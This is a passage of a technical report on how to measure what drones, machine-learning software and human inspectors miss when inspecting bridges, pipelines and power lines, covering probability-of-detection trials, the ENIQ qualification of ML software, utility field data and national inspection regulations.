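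On the validation data, every detection was correct, but the software found only 84% of the grooves. Its depth estimates were off by 4.7% on average. For a groove 40% of the way through the 7.9 mm wall, that is about 0.15 mm. Because the researchers cut the grooves themselves, they could count the ones the software missed, which is not possible when digging only at reported features. But machined grooves have regular shapes and clean edges, and the researchers held the sensors in a fixed position and ran the tool at a steady 0.5 m per second. Corrosion in a working pipeline is less regular, and stress corrosion cracks are far narrower than any of these grooves.

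Detection software can score lower on a working pipeline than on test pipes. The Chinese paper *基于DETR网络的管道超高清漏磁缺陷智能检测识别方法* describes a similar detector, developed with 341 samples from test pipes of several diameters. The detector found 86% of the defects in the test set, with a precision of 90%. Its average precision was 92.5% on the test pipes and 84.9% on a crude oil pipeline in service.

A much larger dataset from working pipelines, *PipeMFL-240K* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), has been available since February 2026. It contains 240,320 magnetic images from 11 pipelines with a total length of about 1,480 km. Six experts drew 191,530 boxes around four kinds of damage (metal loss, clusters of corrosion, and flaws in two kinds of weld) and eight kinds of pipeline part, such as valves and bends. None of the 12 categories is specifically for cracks.

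The detectors did much worse on these images. Huang, Du and Yuan (2026), in *Toward Image–Magnetic Flux Leakage Dual-Modality Inspection of Steel Pipes*, summarize the results for 22 of them:

| Category | Average precision at 50% overlap |
|---|---:|
| All 12 categories, best detectors | 49.8% |
| Valves and sleeves | Above 80% |
| Metal loss | Below 30% |
| Flaws in the welds between pipe sections | Below 30% |

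These scores require only 50% overlap between the software's box and the correct one, so they are more lenient than the mean average precision figures for bridge software. The detectors were good at finding large parts whose positions the owner usually knows already, but poor at finding damage. Metal loss is the most common label in the dataset, so a lack of examples does not explain its low score. Many damaged areas are only a few pixels across, so some failures may be slightly misplaced boxes rather than missed defects.

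The amount of training data also made a large difference. When the researchers cut it to a sixteenth, one detector's score fell from 45% to 17%. Chen and colleagues got much better results from only 134 grooves, probably because their test pipe was much more uniform.

The labels have the same limitation as verification digs. Qu and colleagues compared them with more than 5,000 excavation reports and found that over 98% were correct. This is strong evidence that the marked defects are real, but it does not show how many defects the experts left unmarked.

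Crack data are even scarcer. *A targeted one dimensional fully convolutional autoencoder network for intelligent compression*, a 2025 paper on compressing magnetic data, used test-pipe recordings in which about 95% of the defects were corrosion and 5% were cracks. Data on sizing accuracy are also limited, since Huang and colleagues found few studies that compared software's size estimates with excavated pipe or ultrasonic measurements.

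Inspection companies have better crack data than university researchers do, but they publish less about their results. Eule describes several uses for machine learning in EMAT analysis at ROSEN. A program can rank signals by how likely they are to be reportable cracks, while analysts still review all of them. It can also filter out harmless signals, check the analysts' decisions for consistency and help estimate depth. He gives no detection rates for these uses.

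Filtering out harmless signals carries the same risk as discarding images. A program could repeat the Edson mistake thousands of times faster, especially if it learned from analysts' past decisions. Before the rupture, such a training set would have included the committee's decision as a correct example of metal loss. Eule recommends training on excavation results and on pipe that laboratories have examined in detail, so that the program doesn't copy analysts' mistakes.

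A program could be more useful as a check on the committee. It could compare each downgraded feature with earlier inspections and data from other tools, and flag any that an analyst had previously called a crack. A simple rule would have flagged the Edson feature. Machine learning could help with less obvious combinations, such as a weak crack signal in a dent with some corrosion.

Eule wants suppliers to state the POD, POI, sizing error and false-call rate of such programs, as API 1163 requires for the inspection system as a whole. He also recommends testing them on pipelines and inspection runs that were not used to train them. The test should cover analysts and software working together, since an analyst can reject a crack that the software has correctly marked.

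## Testing a system against human inspectors

Before a drone or program replaces a human inspector, both should search the same structure for defects that someone else has already located. *Development of an Integrated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Validation Center* (Connor and Capa Salinas, 2025) reports that bridge agencies have lacked standard tests of inspection drones, so agencies have had to rely on claims from consultants and vendors.

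### Designing the trial

The organizers need defects whose size and position they know. They can grow cracks in steel, as the Purdue researchers did, or simulate them. The defects should range from obvious to undetectable, with most near the limit of what the system can find, since almost any system will find the largest and miss the smallest.

Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, followed this plan in an X-ray trial. They simulated 105 cracks in a weld, varying their depth, width, position and angle. The angle matters because turning a very narrow crack a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam can erase its signal. If every test crack were at the best angle to the beam, the trial would overstate how well the method works.

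The organizers also have to mix in sound specimens without telling the operators how many. Otherwise, an operator who marks every specimen as defective will get a perfect score. In the X-ray trial, each image contained between zero and three cracks, and five inspectors each viewed the images twice in random order.

The operators must not know where the defects are, so Connor and Capa Salinas, who developed a set of drone tests at Purdue, left the answer key out of their published report. On a working bridge, inspectors often outline cracks with a marker pen, so the organizers have to remove the marks or choose unmarked cracks.

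The test should match the access and weather conditions of a real inspection. The Purdue tests include a chamber that imitates the cramped spaces around bridge members. In a separate shipping container, a fan blows at about 15 mph and repeatedly drops to half speed while the drone photographs resolution charts. Another test measures how long the drone's batteries last at 20°F.

The trial's organizers should score the report that the owner would receive, because it reflects the combined work of the pilot, drone, camera, software and reviewer. Before the trial starts, they need to settle the software version, how close a mark must be to a defect to count as a hit, and how many false calls they will accept.

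The Purdue chamber test grades a final report, and a drone system needs 70% to pass each of three levels. That 70% is a share of points, not a detection rate. Of the first level's 111 points, 60 are for images and resolution charts placed around the chamber and 51 are for steel and concrete specimens. A system with full marks on the images and charts could therefore pass with only 18 of the 51 specimen points. An owner worried about cracks would need to see the crack results separately.

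### The POD curve

The trial gives a size and a result, hit or miss, for each defect. An analyst then fits a curve that shows how the probability of detection (POD) rises with size. A common form is:

POD = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ ln a))

Here a is the size of the defect, and b₀ and b₁ are constants chosen to fit the results. Suppose a trial with cracks measured in millimeters gives b₀ = −2.2 and b₁ = 3.17:

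| Crack depth | POD |
|---:|---:|
| 1 mm | 10% |
| 2 mm | 50% |
| 3 mm | 78% |
| 4 mm | 90% |
| 6 mm | 97% |

The crack size with a POD of 90%, here 4 mm, is called a90. It is only an estimate, because another set of cracks would have given a slightly different curve. Engineers therefore also calculate a90/95, the upper 95% confidence limit on a90. If a90/95 is 5.5 mm, the owner can be 95% confident that the system finds at least 90% of cracks that deep. An owner who has to catch 5 mm cracks would accept this system on its a90 but not on its a90/95. Testing more cracks would narrow the gap between the two figures and might show whether the system meets the 5 mm requirement.

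*Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) reports how well people found simulated cracks in ultrasonic images. The best had an a90/95 of 1 mm with fewer than 20 false calls. Most had an a90/95 between 1 and 2.5 mm with fewer than 30 false calls. False calls should be reported with a90/95, because an inspector can lower a90/95 by reporting more doubtful signals.

A POD curve can hide large differences between defects of the same size. In the X-ray trial, differences between cracks affected the results most, although the inspectors also differed appreciably. The five inspectors made 1,050 attempts to find a crack, but the set contained only 105 cracks. With a sixth inspector, the researchers would have learned more about how people differ, but little about kinds of crack missing from the set.

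### Why 29 hits in 29 trials is just enough

An owner who cares about one size of defect can run a simpler test. If a system's true POD is 90%, its chance of finding all of 29 independent defects is:

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

A perfect score on 29 defects supports the claim that a system's probability of detection (POD) is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. If the POD were exactly 90%, the chance of finding all 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or 0.047, which is just under 5%. A perfect score on 28 defects is not quite enough, because 0.9²⁸ is 0.052, which is just over 5%.

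A single miss is expensive. A system that finds 28 of 29 defects has shown only that its POD is at least about 85%. To support 90% despite misses, the trial has to be larger:

| Misses | Defects needed to support a POD of 90% |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 3 | 76 |

The organizers have to choose the number of defects in advance. If they plan for 29 and add 17 more only after a miss, a system with a true probability of detection of 90% gets a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 4.7% to 7.2%. The result then no longer gives 95% confidence.

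A small trial also rejects many good systems. A system with a true POD of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 defects, and one with a POD of 99% still fails a quarter of the time. A supplier confident in its product should therefore prefer a larger trial that allows some misses.

Higher POD targets require many more test defects. A system that misses none needs 59 defects to support a POD of 95% and 299 to support 99%. The same arithmetic applies to false calls, so a system that makes none on 59 sound specimens has shown that its false-call rate is below 5%.

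The 29 defects must be separate and similar to those on the real structure. Photographing one crack 29 times doesn't count, and finding 29 cracks at rivet holes is little evidence that a system can find cracks at welds.

Comparing two systems is harder than testing one against a fixed target. Suppose a drone and an inspector search for the same 100 cracks. Both find 55, the drone alone finds 15, the inspector alone finds 10, and both miss 20. The drone finds 70 in total and the inspector 65, but only the 25 cracks that just one of them found can help show which is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 10 would happen by chance about 42% of the time.

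### Drones against inspectors at Purdue

Researchers from Utah State University ran one of the few direct comparisons on cracks in known positions. Dorafshan, Maguire and colleagues (2017), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Augmented Bridge Inspection Feasibility Study*, flew small drones around the frame of cracked steel specimens at Purdue and compared the results with the average of 30 hands-on inspectors. An inspector watched live video on a tablet, marked cracks on drawings and later searched 990 photographs on a large monitor. These are the results for 72 girder specimens:

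| Method | Cracks found | Reports that were false | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drone, live video | 64% | 89% | 241 minutes |
| Drone, photographs reviewed later | 61% | 72% | A further 116 minutes |
| Hands-on inspectors, average | 61% | 79% | 144 minutes |

The percentages fit a total of 28 cracks. On that total, the inspector found 18 on live video and 17 in the photographs, and the hands-on average was about 17, so the difference is a single crack. The 72% figure also appears too low. It matches a total of 61 reports, but the researchers' counts for each specimen add up to 81, which would make 79% of the reports false, the same as for hands-on inspectors.

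The drone inspection was also inconsistent. The same inspector reported 159 cracks on live video and 81 in the photographs, but only 53 cracks appeared in both lists. On video, the inspector mistook many scratches and notches in the welds for cracks.

This first comparison relied on one inspector, and individual skill varies widely. Dorafshan and colleagues then had four other bridge inspectors examine the same frame with a drone, after a 20-minute warm-up on a bridge with known cracks. The four inspectors found 50%, 58%, 48% and 60% of the cracks on the specimens they examined. The next table combines their results and weights the hands-on averages by the same mix of cracks. Its total of 120 counts each crack once for every inspector who searched for it.

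| Specimens | Chances to find a crack | Found with the drone | Hands-on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Girders | 78 | 60% | 60% |
| Welded cover plates | 24 | 25% | 62% |
| Riveted cover plates | 18 | 61% | 84% |
| All | 120 | 53% | 64% |

Dorafshan and colleagues describe the drone inspections as comparable in accuracy to hands-on ones, which is true for the girders but not for the welded plates. The drone users found fewer than half as many cracks on the plates, and two of the four found none. The plates are on the underside of the beams, and the drone's camera could tilt only 30° upward, which may explain some of the misses.

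Easy access also helped the hands-on inspectors avoid false reports. On the riveted plates, which they could reach from the ground or a ladder, they found 89% of the cracks on average, and 20% of their reports were false. In the first drone trial, the inspector also found 89% of the cracks on live video, but 88% of the reports were false.

### The same drone on a working bridge

In March 2017, the Utah State team took the drone that had performed best in its earlier tests to a steel bridge over the Fall River near Ashton, Idaho. State inspectors had already found fatigue cracks there. The drone photographed two of them, but the images showed only the marker lines that inspectors had drawn around the cracks, not the cracks themselves.

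Limited access explains much of the failure. The drone flew about 30 cm from the girders at Purdue, but under the Idaho bridge, gusts of up to about 25 mph kept it roughly 75 cm away for most of the flight. In the team's earlier tests, the drone's camera had shown a sample crack only from 25 cm or less. The drone also became unstable over the river because its downward-facing sonar followed the moving water, so the team examined only four of the 15 floor beams. Spider webs and other debris covered some of the welds.

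The researchers also ran crack-detection software on the photographs, and it traced the full length of the marker lines. The software had detected ink, and a new crack would have no ink around it. A careless scorer could still have counted the result as a success because the lines were in the right places.

The National Academies' *Uncrewed Aerial Systems Applications for Bridge Inspections* (2024) describes a similar problem with newer drones. In calibration flights, a hairline crack in steel was visible from up to 5 feet with a small drone and up to 20 feet with a larger one that had a zoom lens. At one bridge, however, known fatigue cracks were hard to identify in the small drone's images unless an earlier inspector had marked them. Finding a crack may therefore require flying closer than seeing one whose location is already known.

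The same project sent drone videos from three sites to three inspectors who had not visited them. The inspectors could rate the condition of most visible parts, but one had to "guesstimate distances", and they could not see some surfaces. The project also gave images of cracked concrete beams to two companies with detection software. One company's results were variable. The other had trained its software only on asphalt, and neither the software nor the company's support staff could find the cracks. The project did not count misses in these small demonstrations, so they reveal practical problems but give no detection rate.

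Many comparisons measure time and access rather than missed defects. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Disruption-free Bridge Inspection Initiative with Robotic Systems*, compared robotic and manual inspection at highway bridges in Missouri. For easily reached bridges with three or four spans, each method took about 30 minutes. They conclude that robots are generally more comprehensive at finding all types of defects because robots' sensors can also detect damage below the surface. But the study's image software recognized only two groups of defects, one for cracking and one mainly for corrosion, and people had to pick out broken concrete and exposed bars from the video. The study had no list of defects to check the results against, so it cannot show whether the robots or the inspectors missed more.

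### Qualifying software: the ENIQ practice

Software is easier to test against human inspectors than a drone is, because the software and the inspectors can read the same data. For *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, researchers gave a machine-learning model and three experienced inspectors the same 200 ultrasonic images, which they had generated for the test and not used in training. *Machine Learning for NDT in the Finnish Nuclear Industry* concludes from recent research that such models can now outperform people at some flaw-detection tasks.

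This kind of trial measures only how well people and software read the data, not whether the sensor registered the crack. Simulated cracks can also favor the software if developers made the training and test cracks the same way. Nuclear operators therefore ask for more evidence before relying on such a model.

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) sets out how nuclear plants can qualify an inspection method. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) combines a technical justification, which is a written case that the method should work, with evidence such as practical trials. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) adapts this approach to software and distinguishes four uses:

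| What the software does | What the operator has to qualify |
|---|---|
| Checks the data separately from a human analyst | The software, because its results may still influence the analyst |
| Alerts an analyst who reads all the data | The software, because its alerts influence the analyst |
| Chooses which parts of the data an analyst reads | Mainly detection and location, because nobody checks the rest |
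| Works alone | Detection, location, type and size |

ENIQ holds that software used only as a second check still needs qualification, because its results could bias the analyst even if the two are supposed to work independently. An operator could argue that it needs none, since the human analysis is complete without it.

An operator first freezes the software so that it tests the same version it will use. The developer describes the training data and demonstrates that they include representative examples of both flaws and sound material. The final test must use a separate qualification dataset. ENIQ accepts a probability-of-detection (POD) curve or another suitable measure and asks for an estimate of its uncertainty, for example from training the model on different parts of the data. Human analysts still take their own blind test.

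Physical reasoning is less useful for qualifying a neural network than for qualifying conventional inspection methods. An engineer qualifying a conventional ultrasonic test can often use a few worst-case cracks and argue from physics that the test will find easier ones too. The cracks that are hardest for a neural network to detect may not be the ones an engineer expects, so ENIQ anticipates that qualification will need more experimental evidence and perhaps different worst cases.

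The freeze is a problem for software that learns from each inspection. ENIQ suggests that an operator could keep using the qualified version while a second version learns, then qualify the second version before using its results. The standards organization ASTM (2021) also limits its guide on assisted defect recognition to software that stays fixed after qualification.

*A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007) explains that qualification usually results in a statement of whether there is high confidence that the inspection will meet its target. Qualification does not necessarily produce a probability of detection (POD), so an owner who needs one to set the time between inspections has to ask for it separately.

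ENIQ wrote its practice for nuclear plants but considers the principles suitable for other industries. Collecting the qualification data would be the hardest part for a bridge owner, because nuclear operators inspect specified components for specified flaws, and bridges vary much more.

### PG&E's inspections by air and from the ground

Power companies have far more field results than bridge researchers, but those results are harder to interpret. In 2025 PG&E found conditions on 24.8% of the structures it inspected by air in districts with a high fire threat. From the ground, it found them on 9.4% of structures in those districts and 17.8% elsewhere. Filsinger Energy Partners break the figures down by urgency:

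| | Air, high-fire-threat districts | Ground, high-fire-threat districts | Ground, elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Structures inspected | 266,810 | 10,133 | 293,387 |
| All tags | 24.8% | 9.4% | 17.8% |
| E tags, low urgency | 22.3% | 7.1% | 10.6% |
| A and X tags, repair within seven days | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

These figures would contradict each other if they were detection rates. Aerial inspection has the highest rate for all tags combined, but ground inspection outside the fire districts has nearly twice the aerial rate for the most urgent tags. Within the fire districts, E tags account for 15.2 of the 15.4 percentage points between aerial and ground inspection.

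A find rate also depends on how many structures have a defect:

find rate = share of structures with a defect × share of those that the inspection finds

A rate of 24.8% could mean that 31% of structures had a defect and the drones found 80% of them, or that 62% had one and the drones found 40%. PG&E inspected different structures by each method, so differences in age, equipment or earlier repairs could explain much of the gap between the two methods' rates. The 10,133 structures inspected from the ground in the fire districts are a small group and may be unusual.

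The drones probably reveal some defects that people on the ground cannot see, such as rot at the top of a pole. To measure the advantage, PG&E could inspect the same random sample of poles by drone and from the ground within a few weeks, without sharing findings between the two inspections. A crew in a bucket truck would then check every pole where the findings differed and some where neither inspection found a defect.

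PG&E has commissioned work closer to this. Thurston, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Analytics for Asset Management*, describe how engineers from PG&E and the consulting firm Exponent analyzed large studies of drone and traditional inspections on transmission and distribution lines. They examined what each method found and missed, and how long equipment survived after an inspection. The published abstract gives no figures.

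Survival analysis can reveal defects that inspections missed. Suppose 10,000 poles pass a drone inspection and 10,000 similar poles pass a ground inspection. If 20 of the first group and 40 of the second fail within a year, the ground inspectors probably missed more defects. The timing of failures also helps, since a pole that fails within weeks probably had a defect at inspection, while one that fails years later may not have. But the comparison works only if the two groups were in similar condition at the start. If PG&E sent drones to its oldest lines, those poles might fail sooner even if the drones missed fewer defects.

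The size of any advantage matters because drone inspections can be expensive. Kaminsky (2026) reports in *Errata Supplemental Testimony of Jennifer Kaminsky* that San Diego Gas & Electric spent an average of $662 per pole on drone inspections and $18 per pole on detailed ground inspections from 2019 to 2023. The drone program was new, and its cost fell from $1,281 per pole in 2019 to $486 in 2023. Drones accounted for $67.2 million of the $75.4 million the company spent on these inspections over the five years.

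Most of the drone inspections were in addition to the company's existing ones, so their value depends on the defects that the other inspections missed. If drones find one additional serious defect for every 200 poles, finding each such defect costs about $132,000 at the average price. That could be well worth the money where a broken part might start a deadly fire, but not if most of the extra findings are minor. The total number of drone findings does not measure that value, because it includes defects that the cheaper inspections would have caught.

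### Estimating misses in service

A trial before purchase cannot show how a system will perform years later, with new cameras, staff and structures. An owner can keep testing it by planting known defects in routine work. In a desktop review, for example, a manager could mix 40 photographs of confirmed defects into the queue without telling the reviewers. If they report 32 of the 40, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 91%.

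Planted photographs test only the reading of images. To test the flight and camera too, the owner has to put damaged parts where the drone will pass, such as on an out-of-service line. Either way, the planted defects must look like part of the ordinary work, or reviewers will learn to recognize the test. The owner also has to remove the planted defects from the records afterwards so that nobody orders a repair.

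The false-call rate can give an earlier warning. ENIQ recommends watching it closely because inspection data contain far more sound material than flaws. Suppose software reviews 10,000 images, 50 of which show a defect. If its false-call rate rises from 5% to 10%, reviewers will notice about 500 extra false calls. If its recall falls from 90% to 80%, it misses only five more defects, which may go unnoticed. But watching the false-call rate will not catch every problem. Darker photographs, for example, could hide both the defects and the marks that normally cause false calls.

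After a failure, the owner can check the old data to find where the inspection went wrong. The I-40 crack was visible in a drone video, but nobody had looked for it there. At Edson, analysts had seen the signal but mislabeled it. If the old images show no sign of the defect, the owner needs a different view or sensor, or more frequent inspections.

A reviewer who knows what broke will find the defect more easily than the original inspector could. The owner can reduce this advantage by mixing the old images with images of similar parts that did not fail, and not telling reviewers which parts failed. Failures are also a biased sample, because most missed defects have not caused one yet.

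PG&E tracks a related measure, the share of serious equipment problems that inspectors find before the equipment fails:

share found in time = problems found ÷ (problems found + failures in service)

If inspectors find 90 problems and 30 other parts fail, the result is 75%. This measure at least counts failures, but inspectors can raise it by tagging more parts that would not have failed soon. Another 90 such tags would raise it to 86% without preventing any failures. PG&E introduced the X tag in 2024, so a change since then may reflect the new category as well as better inspections.

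Two inspection methods can also give an estimate of the defects that both missed. Suppose a drone finds 80 defects, a ground crew finds 60 on the same structures, and 48 are on both lists. The drone found 48 of the crew's 60, or 80%. If it found the same share of all defects, the total is:

80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100

Together the two methods found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 defects, which leaves about eight that neither found. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true number missed anywhere from about three to 20.

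As with repeated inspections, the calculation works only if the misses are independent. If the structures also had 50 defects hidden inside metal or wood, neither the drone nor the crew would find them, so all three counts would stay the same. The estimate would still be eight, but the true number missed by both would be 58.

False calls make the estimate too high. In the first drone trial at Purdue, the two lists had 159 and 81 reports, with 53 in common. The formula gives 243 cracks, but the girders appear to have had only 28. Most of the reports were false, and the same inspector had made both lists. An owner therefore has to confirm the reported defects on the structure before using the formula. The owner also has to open up or cut apart some retired parts to look for defects that neither method can detect.

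## What regulators accept in place of a human inspector

Most inspection rules specify how often someone must inspect an asset and who may do it. None of the rules in the table sets a maximum miss rate for either AI or human inspectors. Some mention detection but leave the figure to the owner or supplier.

| Asset | Usual interval | Who inspects, and how | Rule on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US highway bridges | Two years | A team with a qualified leader at the bridge | None |
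| Japanese road bridges | Five years | A qualified person, close up or by an equivalent method | Must allow an equally good evaluation; no number |
| US pipelines in high-consequence areas | Five years for liquids, seven for gas | The operator, with an in-line tool, pressure test or other permitted method | Operator must allow for the tool's probability of detection (POD); no minimum |
| Canadian pipelines | Set by the operator | The operator, under its own safety program | Set by the operator |
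| California distribution lines | Five years, with patrols every one or two years | The utility, by eye and with routine tests | None |
| British power lines | Often enough to know what work is needed | The network company | None |

### Bridges in the United States

The standard interval between routine inspections of a US bridge is 24 months, according to the copy of the federal rules that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026. It drops to 12 months if the condition of the deck, beams or supports is rated 3 or lower. It can rise to 48 months if all of them are rated 6 or higher and the bridge meets other requirements, such as having no welds of the types most prone to fatigue. States that carry out a more rigorous risk assessment can wait up to 72 months on some bridges, with a brief check halfway through.

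These intervals depend on ratings that vary between inspectors. If ratings follow a bell curve and vary as much as they did in the federal trial of bridge inspectors, about three in ten inspectors would give a 6 or higher to a deck whose average rating is 5. On an otherwise good bridge, rating the deck 6 instead of 5 could double the time until the next inspection.

The rules set detailed qualifications for inspection team leaders. A leader can qualify with an engineering license and six months of inspection experience, with five years of experience and no license, or by either of two routes that combine a degree with experience. All team leaders must complete a training course, score at least 70% on its final exam and take 18 hours of refresher training every five years. The rules do not require them to find known cracks in a test specimen, although the researchers recommended such a test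 after the Purdue trial.

Stricter rules apply to steel parts in tension whose failure may cause part or all of the bridge to collapse because nothing else can take over their load. eCFR's *§ 650.305 Definitions*, current to July 2026, calls these parts nonredundant steel tension members. They need a hands-on inspection, usually every two years. FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023) explains that inspectors have to be close enough to find fatigue cracks early, before the steel breaks.

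FHWA interprets the rule to mean that the inspector must be within arm's length of a beam, so flying a drone that close is not a substitute. The same applies inside hollow beams that a person can enter. If the opening is too small, inspectors should use mirrors or borescopes, which are cameras on a flexible tube.

FHWA's general position is that proven technology may "supplement but not supplant" inspectors and their methods. Drones cannot tap a member with a hammer, for example, or judge how the bridge sounds and moves under traffic. One suitable use, according to the agency, is photographing the river channel from the air. If the photographs show a worrying change, an inspector must investigate it physically.

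This guidance is not legally binding. But the regulation requires a team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout the inspection, so an owner cannot replace the visit with a desktop review. According to ENR, FHWA added no requirements specifically for drone inspections when it revised the regulation in 2022.

After a 2018 evaluation of underwater imaging, FHWA allowed sonar in place of divers for Level I, the general check that begins an underwater bridge inspection. Divers must still do the closer Level II examination, because sonar had not been shown to identify some smaller features that matter for the bridge's condition. FHWA could approve drones in the same way, one task at a time, but it would need similar evidence of what they miss.

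### Japan's catalogue of inspection technologies

Japan allows more substitution for human inspectors. *新技術導入とデジタル化・DXに向けた取組み*, a transport ministry presentation (舟波, 2023), traces the current system to the December 2012 collapse of ceiling panels in the Sasago road tunnel, which killed nine people. In 2014 the ministry ordered inspectors to examine bridges and tunnels at close range every five years. Local governments manage more than 90% of Japan's roughly 730,000 road bridges.

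The ministry, known as MLIT, has since allowed alternatives to close visual inspection. Its 2024 guideline for road bridges, *道路橋定期点検要領（技術的助言）*, keeps the five-year interval and tells inspectors to gather information by close visual inspection or by another method that allows an equally good evaluation.

JBEC's *「橋梁の点検支援技術」に関する公募要領* (2025), a call for developers to submit bridge inspection technologies, states that a qualified person need not view every member close up if another method would clearly lead to an equally reliable decision about the bridge's condition. The qualified person still makes that decision, even when technology replaces some of the close-up viewing.

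MLIT publishes a catalogue of technologies and their performance to help inspectors choose. MLIT's *点検支援技術性能カタログを拡充* (2026) lists 407 technologies as of April 2026, after the ministry added 54. MLIT's *点検支援技術 性能カタログ* (2026), a summary from the following month, lists 215 for bridges. Of these, 91 take images, 48 use other nondestructive tests and 76 measure or monitor the structure.

The ministry sets the standard items that the catalogue lists for each technology, including its conditions of use and the size of its errors. Developers supply the values, and the catalogue also reports the results of checks at sites such as structures managed by the national government, so an owner can compare products on the same terms instead of relying on each supplier's brochure.

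However, being listed in the catalogue does not license a technology for use. The catalogue's 2025 preface, reprinted in Oita Prefecture's *新技術のガイドライン（案）と性能カタログ（案）* (2025), describes the values as figures that developers submitted. It also allows owners to use an unlisted technology if they obtain values for the same standard items and check that the technology suits the purpose.

An owner comparing a camera system with close visual inspection would need to know how many cracks each misses on similar bridges. As with the Iowa State software, a system's accuracy in measuring cracks does not show how many it misses.

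The standard of equal reliability also depends on how good human inspectors are. If they find 65% of cracks, as at Purdue, a drone that finds 65% could count as equivalent even though it misses about a third of them. The drone might also miss different cracks, including more of the dangerous ones.

On the national roads it manages directly, MLIT made these technologies the default for certain inspection tasks on bridges and tunnels in fiscal 2022, on pavements in 2023 and in road patrols in 2025. Inspectors can opt out if the technology would not save effort or maintain quality. The default does not apply to the local governments that own most of the bridges.

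### Pipelines

US pipeline rules already accept machine inspection in place of visual inspection, since an inspector can't see the wall of a buried pipe. In high-consequence areas, the operator must choose an assessment method suited to the threats the pipeline faces. The options include in-line inspection, pressure testing and digging up the pipe to examine it. An operator that wants to use another technology must notify PHMSA 90 days in advance and can proceed if the agency does not object.

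The rules also require operators to have qualified people analyze the data and to allow for the tool's limits, which suppliers state under API 1163. But neither the rules nor that standard sets a minimum probability of detection. An operator could use a tool that finds 70% of cracks of a given size, as long as the operator allowed for the other 30%, for example by inspecting more often.

The US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, may soon require newer editions of some industry standards. According to the law firm Beatty & Wozniak (2026), PHMSA issued direct final rules that would update the standards from January 1, 2027, unless it received objections by June 23, 2026. Adopting the 2021 edition of API 1163 would not set a minimum probability of detection (POD), because that edition also lets suppliers state their own.

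Canada leaves more to the pipeline operator. Its regulator requires each company to have a program for keeping its pipelines sound, and audits that program. It does not regulate the inspection firms that run the tools and read the data, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada. So when the Baker Hughes committee removed the Edson crack from its results, the regulator had direct authority over TC Energy, which did not know about the crack, but not over Baker Hughes.

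TC Energy's own requirements call for tools with at least a 90% probability of detection and an 80% probability of identification for cracks that meet the tool's minimum size. On 36-inch pipelines, tools must detect and correctly identify every crack that is at least 75 mm long and deeper than 5 mm or half the wall thickness. No trial can prove that a tool catches 100% of such cracks. The requirement may not have been met at Edson, where the crack may already have been about 6.2 mm deep when the committee downgraded it.

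The rules allow drones and satellites mainly for patrolling the land above a pipeline for signs of leaks, digging and earth movement. Gas transmission operators must patrol between one and four times a year, depending on the location, and hazardous liquid pipeline operators at least 26 times. The rules already permit walking, driving, flying or "other appropriate means", and PHMSA has accepted drones and satellites in past guidance.

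In July 2025, PHMSA issued a direct final rule to write that guidance into the regulations, but withdrew the rule in October after receiving objections. The Pipeline Safety Trust, an advocacy group, wanted a fuller explanation and questioned how well satellites perform. An aerial patrol company asked for an explicit requirement that images be as good as those from traditional flights. An anonymous commenter wanted a list of conditions that every patrol must be able to observe.

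PHMSA proposed a revised version in April 2026. It would require current information but would not add the performance standards that the commenters requested. The agency acknowledges that low-resolution images may not show some threats and leaves operators responsible for choosing adequate tools. It expects savings of $26.2 million a year. It also expects no harm to safety because operators must already choose methods that meet the existing standard, but that reasoning depends on operators knowing what their images don't show.

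How "current" an image must be could matter as much as its quality. Suppose a crew digs beside a liquid pipeline for five days. If the operator patrols every 14 days, there is a 36% chance of a patrol during the work. If the operator patrols by satellite and needs three days to analyze the images, the satellite must pass in the first two days for the operator to learn of the digging before the crew leaves. The chance of that is 14%. PHMSA has asked whether patrol deadlines should apply to the date of the image, the date of the analysis or both. If only the image date counted, an operator could meet every deadline and still learn of the digging after the crew had left.

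Patrols cover only the surface, so even a perfect one would not have found the cracks at Edson or Kathryn before the pipes broke. Permission to use satellites for patrols therefore does not reduce the need for in-line inspection or pressure tests.

### Power lines

The California Public Utilities Commission's General Order 165 governs the inspection of local power lines. Under the version adopted in December 2017, utilities must patrol overhead distribution lines every year in cities and in areas with a high fire threat, and every two years in other rural areas. A patrol is a simple visual check for obvious hazards. Every five years, utilities must also do a detailed inspection, examining individual pieces of equipment and recording the condition of each.

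The order describes a detailed inspection as a careful visual examination with routine tests where appropriate. It does not specify where the inspector has to be, so it allows more use of drones than the federal bridge rules do. PG&E already inspects most of its distribution structures in high-fire-threat districts from the air.

Wooden poles also need a physical test, which drones cannot replace. If a pole is more than 15 years old and has never had an intrusive inspection, such as drilling into the wood, the utility has to carry one out within ten years. Poles that pass need another test within 20 years. Decay that starts a year after a successful test can spread for 19 years before the next one.

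Utilities report each year how many inspections were due and how many they did not complete. These reports let the commission find overdue inspections but do not measure how many defects the completed inspections missed. For transmission lines, General Order 165 sets no fixed inspection cycle, and utilities write and follow their own procedures.

California also requires electric utilities to submit wildfire mitigation plans to a separate agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety. The plans commit utilities to additional inspections in dangerous areas, with targets mostly set as the number of structures to inspect. The plans can direct drones to places where a missed defect would do the most harm, but these targets still measure only coverage.

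Britain's Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002 set a broader duty, requiring network companies to inspect often enough to know what work is needed to keep their networks safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. Companies must keep records of overhead line inspections for at least ten years. They may use helicopters, drones or people on the ground, and the regulations set no target detection rate. A regulator would have to argue from the evidence that a company inspected too rarely or too poorly, whereas a missed five-year deadline in California is obvious.

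### Railway track

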